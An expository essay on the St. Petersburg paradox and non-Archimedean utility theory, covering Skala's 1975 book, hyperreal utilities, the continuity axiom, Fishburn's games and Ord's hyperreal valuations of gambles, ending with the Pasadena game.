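# Heinz Skala's non-Archimedean utility theory and the St. Petersburg paradox

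## Why is "infinite" not a good enough value for a gamble?

The St. Petersburg paradox is a problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose between options with uncertain results. It concerns a gamble whose expected value is infinite although every prize is finite. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, and it is named after the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, where his cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a treatment of it in 1738. Most writers on the paradox have tried to avoid the infinite value. Another approach is to accept infinite values and express them in a richer number system. Heinz Skala's *Non-Archimedean Utility Theory* (1975) is a general theory of utilities in such systems.

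In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on flip n, the player's prize is 2ⁿ units of utility, where utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the player. So heads on the first flip brings 2 units, heads on the second 4, heads on the third 8. The chance that the first heads comes on flip n is 1/2ⁿ. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability, which here gives

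½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each possible flip adds one unit to the gamble's expected value, so the sum has no finite total. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, reach the same conclusion by shortening the gamble. If it pays nothing unless heads comes within n flips, its expected value is n units. The full gamble is better than every shortened one, so it is worth more than any finite number of units.

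### Two ways out through utility

The early versions of the gamble paid in coins, and the early replies relied on the fact that a rich person gains less from an extra coin than a poor one. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested in 1728 that the utility of a sum of money might be only its square root. With prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, the expected utility is then about 1.7, the utility of 2.9 coins for certain. Daniel Bernoulli used a logarithm, with a similar effect.

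Karl Menger showed in 1934 why this does not go far enough. Suppose utility is the base-2 logarithm of money, so that a prize of 2ⁿ dollars is worth only n units. The gamble's designer can raise the prizes to $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, squaring each time, and their utilities are again 2, 4, 8 and 16. The same method works for any utility function without an upper limit, since for each n some prize is worth at least 2ⁿ units. Peters claimed in 2011 to have found an error in Menger's proof; Varma replies that the proof holds once one compares the gamble with an arbitrarily large sure payment. Stating the prizes directly in utility, as above, makes it unnecessary to convert from money.

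An upper limit on utility removes the infinite value. If nothing can be worth more than 2²⁰ units, roughly a million, flips 1 to 20 still contribute one unit each. All the later flips have a combined probability of 1/2²⁰ and a value capped at 2²⁰ units, so together they contribute one more unit, and the gamble is worth 21. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1970 that utility functions should be bounded for this reason.

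The drawback is that a bound also changes the value of ordinary finite things. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) gives the example of someone who thinks that an additional happy life has the same value however many other lives there are. Bounded utility rules out this view. Russell and Isaacs also find the usual arguments for a bound weak. They distrust the intuition that it is foolish to pay a lot for a tiny chance of a vast prize, because people judge large quantities badly. In one well-known experiment, people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than others would pay to save 2,000.

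### Too high, and too coarse

If utility has no bound, there are two separate complaints to make about the infinite value, and they call for different remedies.

One problem is that an infinite value is too high. An agent who maximises expected value should give up 1,000 units to play, despite a three-in-four chance of winning no more than 4 and only one chance in 512 of winning more than 1,000. Most people find this absurd, but Alan Hájek and Harris Nover used the shortened gambles to argue that any finite price is worth paying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

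The other complaint, which applies even if Hájek and Nover are right, is that the value is too coarse. Decision theorists usually handle sums like this one by adding two new elements, +∞ and −∞, to the real numbers. In the arithmetic Meacham sets out in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, infinity plus any real number is infinity, as is infinity times any positive real number, while infinity minus infinity is undefined. Under these rules, the St. Petersburg gamble ties with several gambles that are plainly better or worse. One is the Petrograd gamble, which Mark Colyvan introduced in 2008 and which adds one unit to every prize.

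| Gamble | Contributions, flip by flip | Standard value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| St. Petersburg | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | ∞ |
| Petrograd | 1½ + 1¼ + 1⅛ + … | ∞ |
| St. Petersburg with every prize doubled | 2 + 2 + 2 + … | ∞ |
| A one-half chance of playing St. Petersburg, otherwise nothing | ½ + ½ + ½ + … | ∞ |

All of these ties violate dominance, the principle that a gamble is better if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. If the same flips determine the prizes of both gambles in each comparison, the Petrograd player ends up one unit ahead whatever happens, and the player with doubled prizes ends up with twice as much. When one player has only a one-half chance of playing, an extra coin can decide whether that player takes part. Someone who plays for certain does equally well if that coin is favourable and better if it is not.

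If the two gambles in a comparison use different coins, this argument no longer works, because a lucky run on one coin can coincide with an unlucky run on the other. Stochastic dominance, a principle Meacham defends, still applies. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility and a higher chance of reaching some. For instance, the St. Petersburg gamble has a one-in-four chance of paying at least 8 units, while a half chance of playing it has only a one-in-eight chance of paying that much. Ranking the two as equal because both have infinite value therefore violates this principle too.

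Keeping the infinite value and using dominance as a separate tie-breaker handles the cases in the table but not many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a variant that pays one unit more than St. Petersburg on every flip except the hundredth, where it pays one unit less. Neither gamble dominates the other in either sense, yet the variant is almost certain to leave the player better off. Ranking it correctly requires weighing a near-certain gain of one unit against a tiny risk of losing one, which is the kind of calculation people use expected values for.

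The problem also affects ordinary choices. Any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so every option with some chance of leading to the St. Petersburg gamble has the same infinite value. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, applied this to Pascal's argument that one should believe in God because salvation is infinitely good. A person who goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up a believer, so going for a beer has the same infinite expected value as a life of devotion, and so does everything else. Hájek took this to refute the use of such infinite utilities in decision theory and suggested replacing them with finer infinite numbers.

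### The axiom that keeps infinite values out

The axioms of orthodox decision theory keep this problem from arising. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a real-valued utility. One of the four is the continuity axiom, which many authors call the Archimedean axiom. *On the Foundations of Game Theory* uses a form which states that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then some mixture of A and C is worse than B and some other mixture is better. A mixture here is a lottery that yields A with some probability strictly between 0 and 1, and C otherwise.

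Suppose A is worth 1 unit, B is worth 2, and C is infinitely valuable. Any mixture of A and C that gives C some chance, even one in a billion, has infinite expected value and so is better than B. The axiom fails because no mixture is worse than B. The St. Petersburg gamble can serve as C, even though its prizes are all finite.

This is also how the axiom leads to bounded utility, though only with a further assumption. Continuity by itself rules out infinite values but allows an unbounded scale of finite ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes, where the question of a bound does not arise. It arises once the agent must also rank gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, since an unbounded scale contains all the prizes needed to build a St. Petersburg gamble.

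Should a rational agent accept the axiom? It fails for someone who wants above all to avoid bankruptcy and compares expected wealth only between gambles with the same risk of bankruptcy. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) describes this policy, following the economist John Chipman. Let A be bankruptcy, B a good income and C a slightly better one. Every mixture of A and C carries some risk of bankruptcy, so this person ranks them all below B, whereas the axiom requires at least one to be better than B.

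The standard reply is that people who say this do not act on it. They will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a small chance of death for a small gain. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, answers that this does not show that refusing such a risk is irrational. But he finds that it is hard to reject the axiom only in part. Suppose outcomes are arranged from worst to best in small steps, and the agent would swap each one for some gamble between its two neighbours. Suppose also that a higher chance of the good result can always make up for a slightly worse bad result. A chain of such trades then ends with the agent risking the worst outcome for a tiny improvement. To stop the chain, the agent has to pick a threshold and refuse trades that cross it, and for someone who fears bankruptcy, the obvious threshold is bankruptcy.

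Russell and Isaacs go further and see little in the axiom's favour except that it makes the mathematics easier. That seems a weak reason to make it a requirement of rationality. But an agent who drops it needs something other than real numbers to measure value. Blume and colleagues mostly use lists of real numbers compared in dictionary order, so later entries matter only when earlier ones tie. As an alternative, they cite Skala and others, who use the numbers of nonstandard analysis, of which the hyperreals are the best known.

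### Building the hyperreals

The hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal members. The more familiar infinite numbers are of little use here. Infinite cardinals, which measure the sizes of infinite sets, have the same problem shown in the table, because adding 1 to an infinite cardinal or doubling it does not change it.

A hyperreal starts out as an endless sequence of real numbers. The ordinary number 5 becomes 5, 5, 5, …, and we add or multiply two sequences position by position. These sequences are not yet a good number system, because the product of two nonzero sequences can be zero, which is impossible for real numbers. For example, 1, 0, 1, 0, … times 0, 1, 0, 1, … is 0 at every position.

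The cure is to treat two sequences as the same number when they agree at a "large" set of positions. The rule that decides which sets count as large is an ultrafilter, and it has to satisfy these conditions:

- The set of all positions is large, and so is any set that leaves out only finitely many.
- A set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.
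- Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large.

By the last condition, either the set of odd positions is large or the set of even positions is. If the odd set is large, then 1, 0, 1, 0, … equals 1 and the other sequence equals 0, so their product is 0, as it should be.

Many ultrafilters satisfy the conditions, and nobody can write one out in full, because the proof that they exist relies on the axiom of choice. Whether 1, 0, 1, 0, … equals 1 or 0 therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter. But when one sequence is larger than another at all but finitely many positions, it represents the larger number under every such ultrafilter. The examples below are all of this kind.

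The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents a number that Ord calls ω (not the ordinal of that name). The sequence exceeds a million from position 1,000,001 onwards, so ω is greater than a million, and by the same reasoning it is greater than every real number. Adding 1 gives 2, 3, 4, …, which is larger by 1 at every position, so ω + 1 exceeds ω by exactly 1. Doubling ω gives 2, 4, 6, …, so 2ω exceeds ω by ω. Halving it gives ½, 1, 1½, 2, …. This sequence takes twice as long to pass a million but then stays above it, so ω/2 is smaller than ω but still infinite. The reciprocal 1/ω is the sequence 1, ½, ⅓, …. Every term is positive, but the terms eventually fall below any positive real number, so 1/ω is an infinitesimal.

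By the transfer principle, every first-order statement that is true of the real numbers is also true of the hyperreals, so there is no need to check each law of arithmetic in this way. A first-order statement can generalise over numbers but not over sets of numbers. Examples are "x + 1 is greater than x" and "every number except zero has a reciprocal". The statement that every set of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound is not first-order, and it fails for the hyperreals. The finite hyperreals all lie below ω, but they have no least upper bound, because subtracting 1 from any infinite number above them leaves a smaller infinite number that is also above them.

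The hyperreals are also non-Archimedean, meaning that some values exceed every finite multiple of others. For example, no finite number of 1s adds up to ω. Many sizes lie between the finite numbers and ω. One is √ω, which is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω. Ord points out that dictionary-style lists of real numbers cannot represent this dense range of infinities.

*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2021) offers some simple test cases. A coin flip brings infinite utility on heads and, on tails, either nothing, a gain of 10,000 units or a loss of 10,000. The standard value is ∞ in each case, though the flip with the extra gain is obviously the best and the one with the loss is the worst. If the infinite prize is worth ω, the values are ω/2, ω/2 + 5,000 and ω/2 − 5,000, which rank the flips correctly. A fair flip between an infinite gain and an equal infinite loss has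 no standard value, but here its value is ω/2 − ω/2 = 0. These cases are easy because one of the prizes already has infinite value. The prizes of the St. Petersburg gamble are all finite, so any infinite hyperreal has to come from how they are added up.

The continuity axiom still fails if probabilities must be real numbers. If A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and C is worth ω, any gamble between A and C with a positive real chance of C is better than B. When all three values are real, the gamble is always exactly as good as B at some probability of C, namely (B − A)/(C − A). By transfer, the same formula works for hyperreals, and here it gives the infinitesimal probability 1/(ω − 1). One can therefore either abandon the axiom or restate it to allow infinitesimal probabilities, and Ord considers both reasonable.

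## What did Skala's theory establish?

Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, traces non-Archimedean utility theory to two 1954 papers in the same volume and names Skala among the later contributors. Robert Thrall's paper described applications of Melvin Hausner's theory of multidimensional utility, which uses lists of real numbers in dictionary order. Skala instead used single numbers from nonstandard analysis, which Abraham Robinson had created in the 1960s.

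Skala presented a first result on non-Archimedean utilities at a game theory workshop in Berkeley in 1970 and published a paper, *Nonstandard Utilities and the Foundation of Game Theory*, in 1974. His 138-page book, *Non-Archimedean Utility Theory* (1975), is essentially a translation of his habilitation thesis (the German qualification for a professorship), which the University of Heidelberg accepted in February 1973.

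Most of the book is about which preferences numbers can represent and what kind of numbers this requires. The first chapter introduces preference orderings and the idea of a utility theory. The second covers ordinal utility, where the numbers only have to put the options in the right order. It moves from the classical theorems and dictionary-style utilities to a section entitled "Non-Standard Utility Functions Always Exist". The third uses mathematical logic to study number systems rich enough to represent many different orderings. The fourth covers preferences with more structure than a ranking, such as those between options that vary in several respects. The fifth has sections on a generalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, on games, and on judgements that one event is more likely than another.

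There is no documented basis for attributing a value for the St. Petersburg gamble to Skala. No section title in his *Non-Archimedean Utility Theory* mentions the paradox, and later authors cite the book for other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* lists it, under the name "Skalia", as a presentation of decision theory without the continuity axiom. *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (Rizza, 2015) cites it for the existence theorem. Neither source credits Skala with a value for the gamble, nor does Herzberg.

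### Why a utility function always exists

As Rizza states the existence theorem, every complete and transitive preference has a utility function with values in some ultrapower of the real numbers, an extension of the reals built with an ultrafilter. A preference is complete if the agent can compare any two options. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

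Real-valued utility functions cannot represent every preference order. The best-known counterexample, which the economist Gérard Debreu introduced in 1954, is the dictionary order on pairs of real numbers, where the second number only breaks ties. Suppose a real-valued function u represented this order. For every real number r, the pair (r, 1) ranks above (r, 0), so at least one fraction lies between u(r, 0) and u(r, 1). These intervals cannot overlap for different values of r, because any pair with a larger first number ranks higher. Each real number would therefore have its own fraction. But there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many fractions, so no such function exists.

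Adding a single positive infinitesimal ε is enough to solve this problem. Each pair (r, s) is assigned the value r + εs. If two pairs have different first numbers, the pair with the larger first number has the larger value, because no real multiple of ε can outweigh a nonzero real difference. If the first numbers are equal, the pair with the larger second number has the larger value.

For preferences in general, the standard argument starts with finite sets of options, where numerical values are easy to assign. We rank the members of a finite set F from worst to best and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, giving equally good options the same number. An option x then has a value in every finite set that contains it, and we assign it 0 for the sets that do not. This family of values plays the role that a sequence played in the construction of ω, except that it is indexed by finite sets of options.

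For every option x, the finite sets containing x must form a large collection under the ultrafilter. Such an ultrafilter exists because any finite number of options occur together in some finite set. If the agent prefers y to x, then y has the higher number in every finite set that contains both. These sets form a large collection, so y's hyperreal is larger than x's. If the agent is indifferent between x and y, their hyperreals are equal. Skala's original proof is probably similar, because his section on ultraproducts comes shortly before the existence theorem and Rizza also places the theorem's values in an ultrapower.

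Although such utilities always exist, no single number system serves every agent. There are only as many hyperreals built from sequences as there are real numbers, so an agent with more levels of preference needs a larger system. For the dictionary order and many of its relatives, Rizza shows that the choice of system hardly matters, since the formula r + εs and its extensions work in any elementary extension of the reals (one that obeys the same first-order laws) with a positive infinitesimal. Most of these results can be proved without the axiom of choice if one gives up some of the usual laws of arithmetic.

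A more serious limit for the St. Petersburg gamble is that the values only show how the options rank. Suppose someone prefers more money to less, and the options are all the amounts between $0 and $1, including fractions of a cent. Infinitely many of these amounts are smaller than 50 cents. The finite sets that contain 50 cents and at least a million smaller amounts form a large collection, and the same is true for any other number in place of a million. The construction therefore gives 50 cents an infinite value. An ordinary function that gives it the value ½ can represent the same preferences, so an infinite value of this kind doesn't show that an option is infinitely good.

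### Gambles without the continuity axiom

To support expected values, a utility function must not only rank the options but also assign each mixture its expected value. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows when a real-valued function of this kind exists. Its main condition besides continuity is the independence axiom, under which A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A with a third option C is at least as good as the same mixture of B with C.

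Bartha (2007) points out in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* that the standard ∞ also violates independence, because mixing two unequal options with an infinite prize makes them tie. If the prize is worth ω instead, the mixtures keep their order, as in Chen and Rubio's coin flips, and independence holds. With hyperreal utilities and real probabilities, only the continuity axiom must be dropped.

Pruss (2024), in *The hyperreals and the von Neumann*, gives a short proof of the converse, that every agent who satisfies the other axioms has hyperreal utilities. He describes the proof as largely well known. If there are finitely many basic outcomes, Hausner's theorem represents the agent's preferences by lists of real numbers in dictionary order. A list (u₀, u₁, u₂) can be turned into the single hyperreal u₀ + u₁ε + u₂ε², where ε is a positive infinitesimal, and the utility of a mixture is still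 the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. If there are infinitely many basic outcomes, the ultraproduct argument applies again, with finite groups of outcomes and all their mixtures in place of finite sets. Pruss adds, with some hesitation, that Skala's 1974 paper contains the result that such utilities exist.

Herzberg's 2009 theorem is less general but easier to interpret. It concerns an agent who has ordinary outcomes to choose from and a few special ones, x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, each better than the one before. The agent's preferences must meet these conditions:

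- They are complete, transitive and independent.
- Continuity holds among mixtures of ordinary outcomes.
- Each special outcome is incommensurably better than everything below it. Any real chance of x₁, however small, with any ordinary outcome otherwise, is better than any ordinary outcome for certain. The same goes for x₂ compared with x₁ and the ordinary outcomes, and so on upwards.

Herzberg proves that an agent meets these conditions if and only if some utility function respects mixing and gives the special outcomes the values I, I², I³ and so on, where I is an infinite hyperreal. He illustrates this with a commander who would risk all supplies to save manpower and nearly everything to win the war. Supplies have finite values, manpower is worth I and victory is worth I². A one-in-a-thousand chance of victory is worth I²/1000, which is more than the value of manpower because I is greater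 than 1,000.

The proof builds the scale from the bottom, starting with the ordinary outcomes. These satisfy all the classical axioms, so they have real utilities. The next step adds x₁ by considering gambles that yield x₁ with probability p and otherwise some ordinary gamble y. Of two such gambles, the one with the higher p is better, by the incommensurability condition. If p is the same in both, the one with the better ordinary part is better, by independence. This is a dictionary order again, and the value pI + (1 − p)u(y) gives the same order. The same step then adds x₂ and the rest.

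I can be any infinite hyperreal. An agent whose special outcome is worth ω has exactly the same preferences among these gambles as one for whom it is worth 2ω, √ω or ω². These hyperreals differ in size, but we can't tell which one an agent assigns from choices between gambles with real probabilities. Bartha raises a related worry about what such values mean, since we can interpret real utilities through preferences for gambles but have no equally simple way to interpret surreal or list-valued ones.

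Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, offers a way to fix the sizes by allowing hyperreal probabilities. He modifies the continuity axiom so that the mixing probabilities may be infinitesimally close to 0 or 1, and calls the result infinitesimal continuity. Preferences over gambles with hyperreal probabilities have a hyperreal utility function that respects mixing if and only if they are complete, transitive, independent and infinitesimally continuous. The proof applies the transfer principle to the classical theorem, so the result covers only "internal" preferences, roughly those definable in the language to which the principle applies.

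With infinitesimal probabilities, an agent's choices can distinguish a utility of ω from one of 2ω. If getting nothing is worth 0, an agent who is indifferent between 1 unit for certain and a 1/ω chance of salvation values salvation at ω. If the agent is indifferent at a chance of 1/(2ω) instead, salvation is worth 2ω. Only the unit and zero point remain arbitrary, as with ordinary utilities. Herzberg accepts that this requires the agent to have definite preferences among infinitesimal chances. It is hard to see how a real person's choices could reveal such preferences.

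### Games with infinite payoffs

Thrall had also concluded in 1954 that non-Archimedean utilities were "perfectly satisfactory for game theory", and several well-known authors repeated the claim. Peter Fishburn, who says he had believed it himself, showed in *On the Foundations of Game Theory* (1971) that it is false even for the simplest games. These are finite zero-sum games, in which two players each have a finite number of moves and one player's gain is the other's loss. With real payoffs, each player has a best mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to the moves so as to give the best guaranteed result. Together, the two strategies form an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

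The following game is one of Fishburn's counterexamples, rewritten with hyperreal payoffs. The first player picks the row, the second player picks the column, and the table shows what the first receives from the second.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | ω |

If the first player picks Top with probability a, the expected payoff is a when the second player goes Left and (1 − a)ω when the second player goes Right. For any real a below 1, the second amount is infinite, so the guaranteed payoff is a. Raising a toward 1 keeps improving this guarantee, but at a = 1 the payoff is 0 if the second player goes Right, so the guarantee drops to 0 and no real probability is best.

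The second player does have one, which is to play Left for certain and never pay more than 1. The game is still unstable. If the second player plays Left, the first does best with Top. The second then switches to Right, the first switches to Bottom, and the second returns to Left.

Hyperreal probabilities solve the problem. The first player should make the two expected payoffs equal, so a = (1 − a)ω, which gives a = ω/(1 + ω). This is just below 1 and leaves an infinitesimal probability of 1/(1 + ω) for Bottom. It guarantees the first player an expected payoff of ω/(1 + ω). If the second player plays Left with the same probability, the first player cannot expect more than that, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

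In another of Fishburn's games, both players have a best real strategy, but there is still no equilibrium. In hyperreal terms, the first player wins 1 if the two moves match, plus an infinitesimal bonus ε for choosing the first row. Each player's best real strategy is to choose both moves with equal probability. But if the second player does this, the first player prefers to choose the first row every time and collect the bonus. In the hyperreal solution, the second player chooses the move that matches the first row with probability (1 − ε)/2, slightly less than one half, which cancels the bonus.

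These repairs always work because, for a payoff table of any given size, the existence of best strategies is a first-order statement and so transfers to the hyperreals. Fishburn's judgment that game theory without the Archimedean axiom is "rather barren" depends on restricting probabilities to real numbers. The repair may still have little practical value, since no finite series of coin flips produces an infinitesimal probability.

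The later literature gives no basis for crediting Skala with the hyperreal solution, although his 1974 paper appeared in the same journal as Fishburn's and its title suggests an answer to him. Herzberg lists the paper without describing its results, and Pruss mentions it only for the existence of nonstandard utilities.

### From finite to infinite mixtures

In Herzberg's theorems and in these games, some outcome is infinitely good. The St. Petersburg gamble has no such outcome, but requires finite utilities with no upper limit. Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, explains that this is a separate matter. Robert Aumann had objected that if utilities were unbounded, some prize would be so good that a tiny chance of it, with some bad outcome otherwise, would be better than a long and happy life. Lehmann answers that this is no objection to infinite utilities, since an agent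 can give the long and happy life an infinite value and rank nothing above it. A theory of infinite utilities therefore need not deal with the St. Petersburg gamble.

The representation theorems also do not determine what the gamble is worth. Herzberg's 2009 theorem covers only finite mixtures of the basic outcomes, so when those outcomes are the prizes, it excludes the gamble, which has infinitely many. One can add the gamble itself as a basic outcome, but its value then only reflects the preferences the agent already has about it.

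These preferences can be absurd. Suppose the agent values the St. Petersburg gamble at 3 units. The first flip gives a one-half chance of winning 2 units and a one-half chance of continuing, so the gamble is worth 1 plus half the value of the rest of the game. The rest must be worth 4 after one tail. By the same calculation, it is worth 4 after two tails, 0 after three and −16 after four. But after three tails the smallest prize left is 16 units, so a value of 0 makes no sense. The agent still violates none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, not even continuity, because those axioms only concern finite mixtures.

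Dominance rules this out, since comparing the gamble with its shortened versions excludes every finite value. But every infinite hyperreal is again still possible. If the gamble is worth I, the rest of the game after k tails is worth 2ᵏ(I − k), which is infinite for any infinite I. Infinitesimal probabilities can reveal which infinite value an agent already gives the gamble, but not which one fits the prizes.

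Skala's generalisation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory may have covered more than finite mixtures, but no author who cites him reports such a result.

The obvious extension, an independence axiom for infinite mixtures, is unavailable in any case. Under such an axiom, replacing every component of an infinite mixture with something better would make the whole better. Russell and Isaacs show that anyone with St. Petersburg preferences violates a principle of this sort, which they call Countable Independence. Every prize in the St. Petersburg gamble is finite, so the gamble is better than any of its prizes. Replacing each prize with a ticket for a new St. Petersburg gamble therefore improves every component. But the result leads to a St. Petersburg gamble whatever happens, so it is worth just as much as the original.

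## Can hyperreal values rank gambles with infinite expectation?

Assigning a particular infinite value to a gamble with finite prizes requires a way to add up infinitely many contributions. Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite*, released in September 2025, contains the fullest recent method. The ordinary value of an infinite sum is the limit of its partial sums (the totals after one term, two terms, three terms and so on), which is ∞ if they grow without bound. Ord instead treats the whole sequence of partial sums as a hyperreal, so that in effect the sum runs up to ω rather than ∞.

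If we add up the St. Petersburg gamble flip by flip, the partial sums are 1, 2, 3, …, so the gamble is worth ω. Doubling the prizes doubles this to 2ω, and a half chance of playing is worth ω/2. In the Petrograd gamble, the extra unit adds ½ + ¼ + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ after n flips, so the total is ω + 1 − 1/2^ω. The last term is infinitesimal and can be rounded off. All four gambles are now in the right order. The variant that pays one unit more than St. Petersburg, except on the hundredth flip, where it pays one less, is also ranked correctly. It is better than St. Petersburg by 1 − 1/2⁹⁹, up to an infinitesimal.

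The representation theorems do not establish whether prizes should be added up this way. A reader of Ord's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why an agent who drops the continuity axiom should still care about expected values, since the usual justification for doing so relies on that axiom. Ord replied that there are probably other justifications, but that he had not checked.

### Three places to stop

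The value ω appears only in a footnote of Ord's paper. His main calculation multiplies each utility level 1, 2, 3, … by its probability. (The text describes a 1/2ⁿ chance of winning n units, which has an expected value of only 2, but the calculation uses the usual prizes of 2ⁿ.) Most levels match no prize and contribute 0, so the sum is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + …, with partial sums 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …. The kth partial sum is the whole part of log₂ k, so Ord values the gamble at the whole part of log₂ ω, denoted L here.

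L is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω. Ord calls such numbers lesser infinities, and when we add by size of prize, no gamble with finite prizes can be worth more than a lesser infinity. Lesser infinities can still differ greatly in size. If the prizes are 4, 16, 64 and so on, with the same chances as before, the gamble is worth between √ω − 2 and 2√ω. Any positive real probability of playing that gamble is then better than playing St. Petersburg for certain.

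Adding by size is attractive because the value depends only on the prizes and their probabilities, not on the device that produces them. But changing the prizes also changes which of them fall below the cut-off. Suppose we include only prizes of at most 2ᵏ. The sum for the St. Petersburg gamble then has k terms of 1. The doubled gamble starts at 4 rather than 2, so its sum has only k − 1 terms of 2, and its value is 2L − 2 instead of 2L. With tripled prizes, the value falls short of 3L by either 3 or 6, depending on the ultrafilter.

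The Petrograd gamble, with prizes of 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on, is a more serious case. If we count only prizes up to 8, St. Petersburg's expectation is 3, from the prizes 2, 4 and 8. Petrograd's is 1½ + 1¼ = 2¾, from the prizes 3 and 5. If we raise the cut-off to 9, Petrograd's expectation rises to 3⅞, and it stays higher than St. Petersburg's until the cut-off reaches 16. In general, at a cut-off of 2ᵏ, St. Petersburg's expectation is k and Petrograd's is k − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, because Petrograd's next prize, 2ᵏ + 1, is one unit above the cut-off.

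So Petrograd is ahead at every position except the powers of 2 (starting from 2). Infinitely many positions are powers of 2 and infinitely many are not, so some ultrafilters count the powers of 2 as large. Under those ultrafilters, the Petrograd gamble is worth 2/ω less than the St. Petersburg gamble, even though it pays one unit more whatever happens. Ord presents respect for dominance as a benefit of hyperreal values, but when the sums are ordered by size of prize, whether the values respect dominance depends on the ultrafilter.

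Ord recognises the problem with doubling and suggests a different rule that might avoid it. The rule integrates the gamble's quantile function, which means arranging the outcomes from worst to best and adding up their utility across the probability scale from 0 to 1. Since the function goes to infinity at 1, Ord's general method is to stop at 1 − 1/ω. The St. Petersburg gamble then has a value Q between L and L + 1. Doubling every prize exactly doubles Q, and adding one unit to every prize adds 1 − 1/ω to Q.

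Ord hopes that such values will also be proportional to probabilities, but with this stopping point they are not. A half chance of playing has the value Q/2 − ½ rather than Q/2, because the prizes occupy only the top half of the scale and cutting off the last 1/ω removes twice as large a share of them.

| Gamble | By number of flips | By size of prize | By quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| St. Petersburg | ω | L | Q |
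| Petrograd | ω + 1 − 1/2^ω | L + 1 − 1/2^L, or L − 2/ω | Q + 1 − 1/ω |
| St. Petersburg with every prize doubled | 2ω | 2L − 2 | 2Q |
| A one-half chance of playing St. Petersburg | ω/2 | L/2 | Q/2 − ½ |

### Which ultrafilter, and why ω?

Adding by flips gives the simplest values, but for some gambles the value still depends on the ultrafilter. Suppose a player wins n × 2ⁿ units if the first heads comes on an odd flip n, and loses that much if it comes on an even one. The contributions to the expectation are 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, with partial sums 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The gamble is infinitely good, with value ω/2 + ½, if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions, and infinitely bad, with value −ω/2, if it contains the set of even positions.

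Ord considers leaving such sums undefined, or picking one ultrafilter and accepting that the choice is arbitrary. He settles on counting a claim as true only if it holds under every ultrafilter. It is then indeterminate whether the gamble above is better than nothing, but raising its first prize by 14 units still makes it better by exactly 7. He also considers averaging over ultrafilters, which would give this gamble a value of ¼, but he has no definition of the average.

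Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) mentions the underdetermined ultrafilter as a new problem that the proposal creates. Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, is much less worried. To him, Ord's examples seem contrived, intuitively unclear, or harmless because the ultrafilter only changes the value by a constant. In the Petrograd comparison, the ultrafilter changes the value by only about one unit, but I think that is harmful because one unit is enough to reverse an obvious ranking.

 

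A different number system would not help much here. Ord cites results by Zame, Lauwers and Dubey on rankings of infinite utility streams in which any improvement to a stream raises its rank and reordering finitely many of its terms does not change it. Any such ranking either leaves some pairs of streams unranked or relies on the axiom of choice.

The choice of ω as the stopping point is arbitrary too. Stopping at ω/2 or ω² would also include every finite flip, and there is no smallest infinite hyperreal to choose instead. Ord suggests that we might declare ω the unit of the infinite, much as any platinum rod could have served as the metre. This works for rankings as long as every gamble has the same stopping point. If one gamble's partial sums exceed another's from some flip onwards, the first gamble has the higher value at every infinite stopping point.

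What counts as a step is harder to settle by convention. If we count the flips in pairs, the St. Petersburg gamble contributes 2 + 2 + 2 + … and is worth 2ω, as much as the doubled gamble counted flip by flip. If the player starts with a practice flip that doesn't count, the contributions are 0 + 1 + 1 + … and the value drops to ω − 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version without flips, in which a dart lands at random between 0 and 1. The first half of the line corresponds to heads on the first flip, the next quarter to heads on the second, and so on. Unlike lengths, which can all be measured with the same metre rod, the coin and dart gambles have no step in common.

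### The Pasadena game and the price of unbounded utility

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published the best-known example of dependence on order in 2004. In their Pasadena game, a player whose first heads comes on flip n wins 2ⁿ/n units if n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n if n is even. Flip by flip, the expected value is

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + … = ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose the payoffs are written on cards, one for each n, and someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The game is the same, but the sum can change. If two losses follow each gain, the same terms give 1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + …, which adds up to half the original total. By a theorem of Bernhard Riemann, other orders can give any total, including ∞ and −∞.

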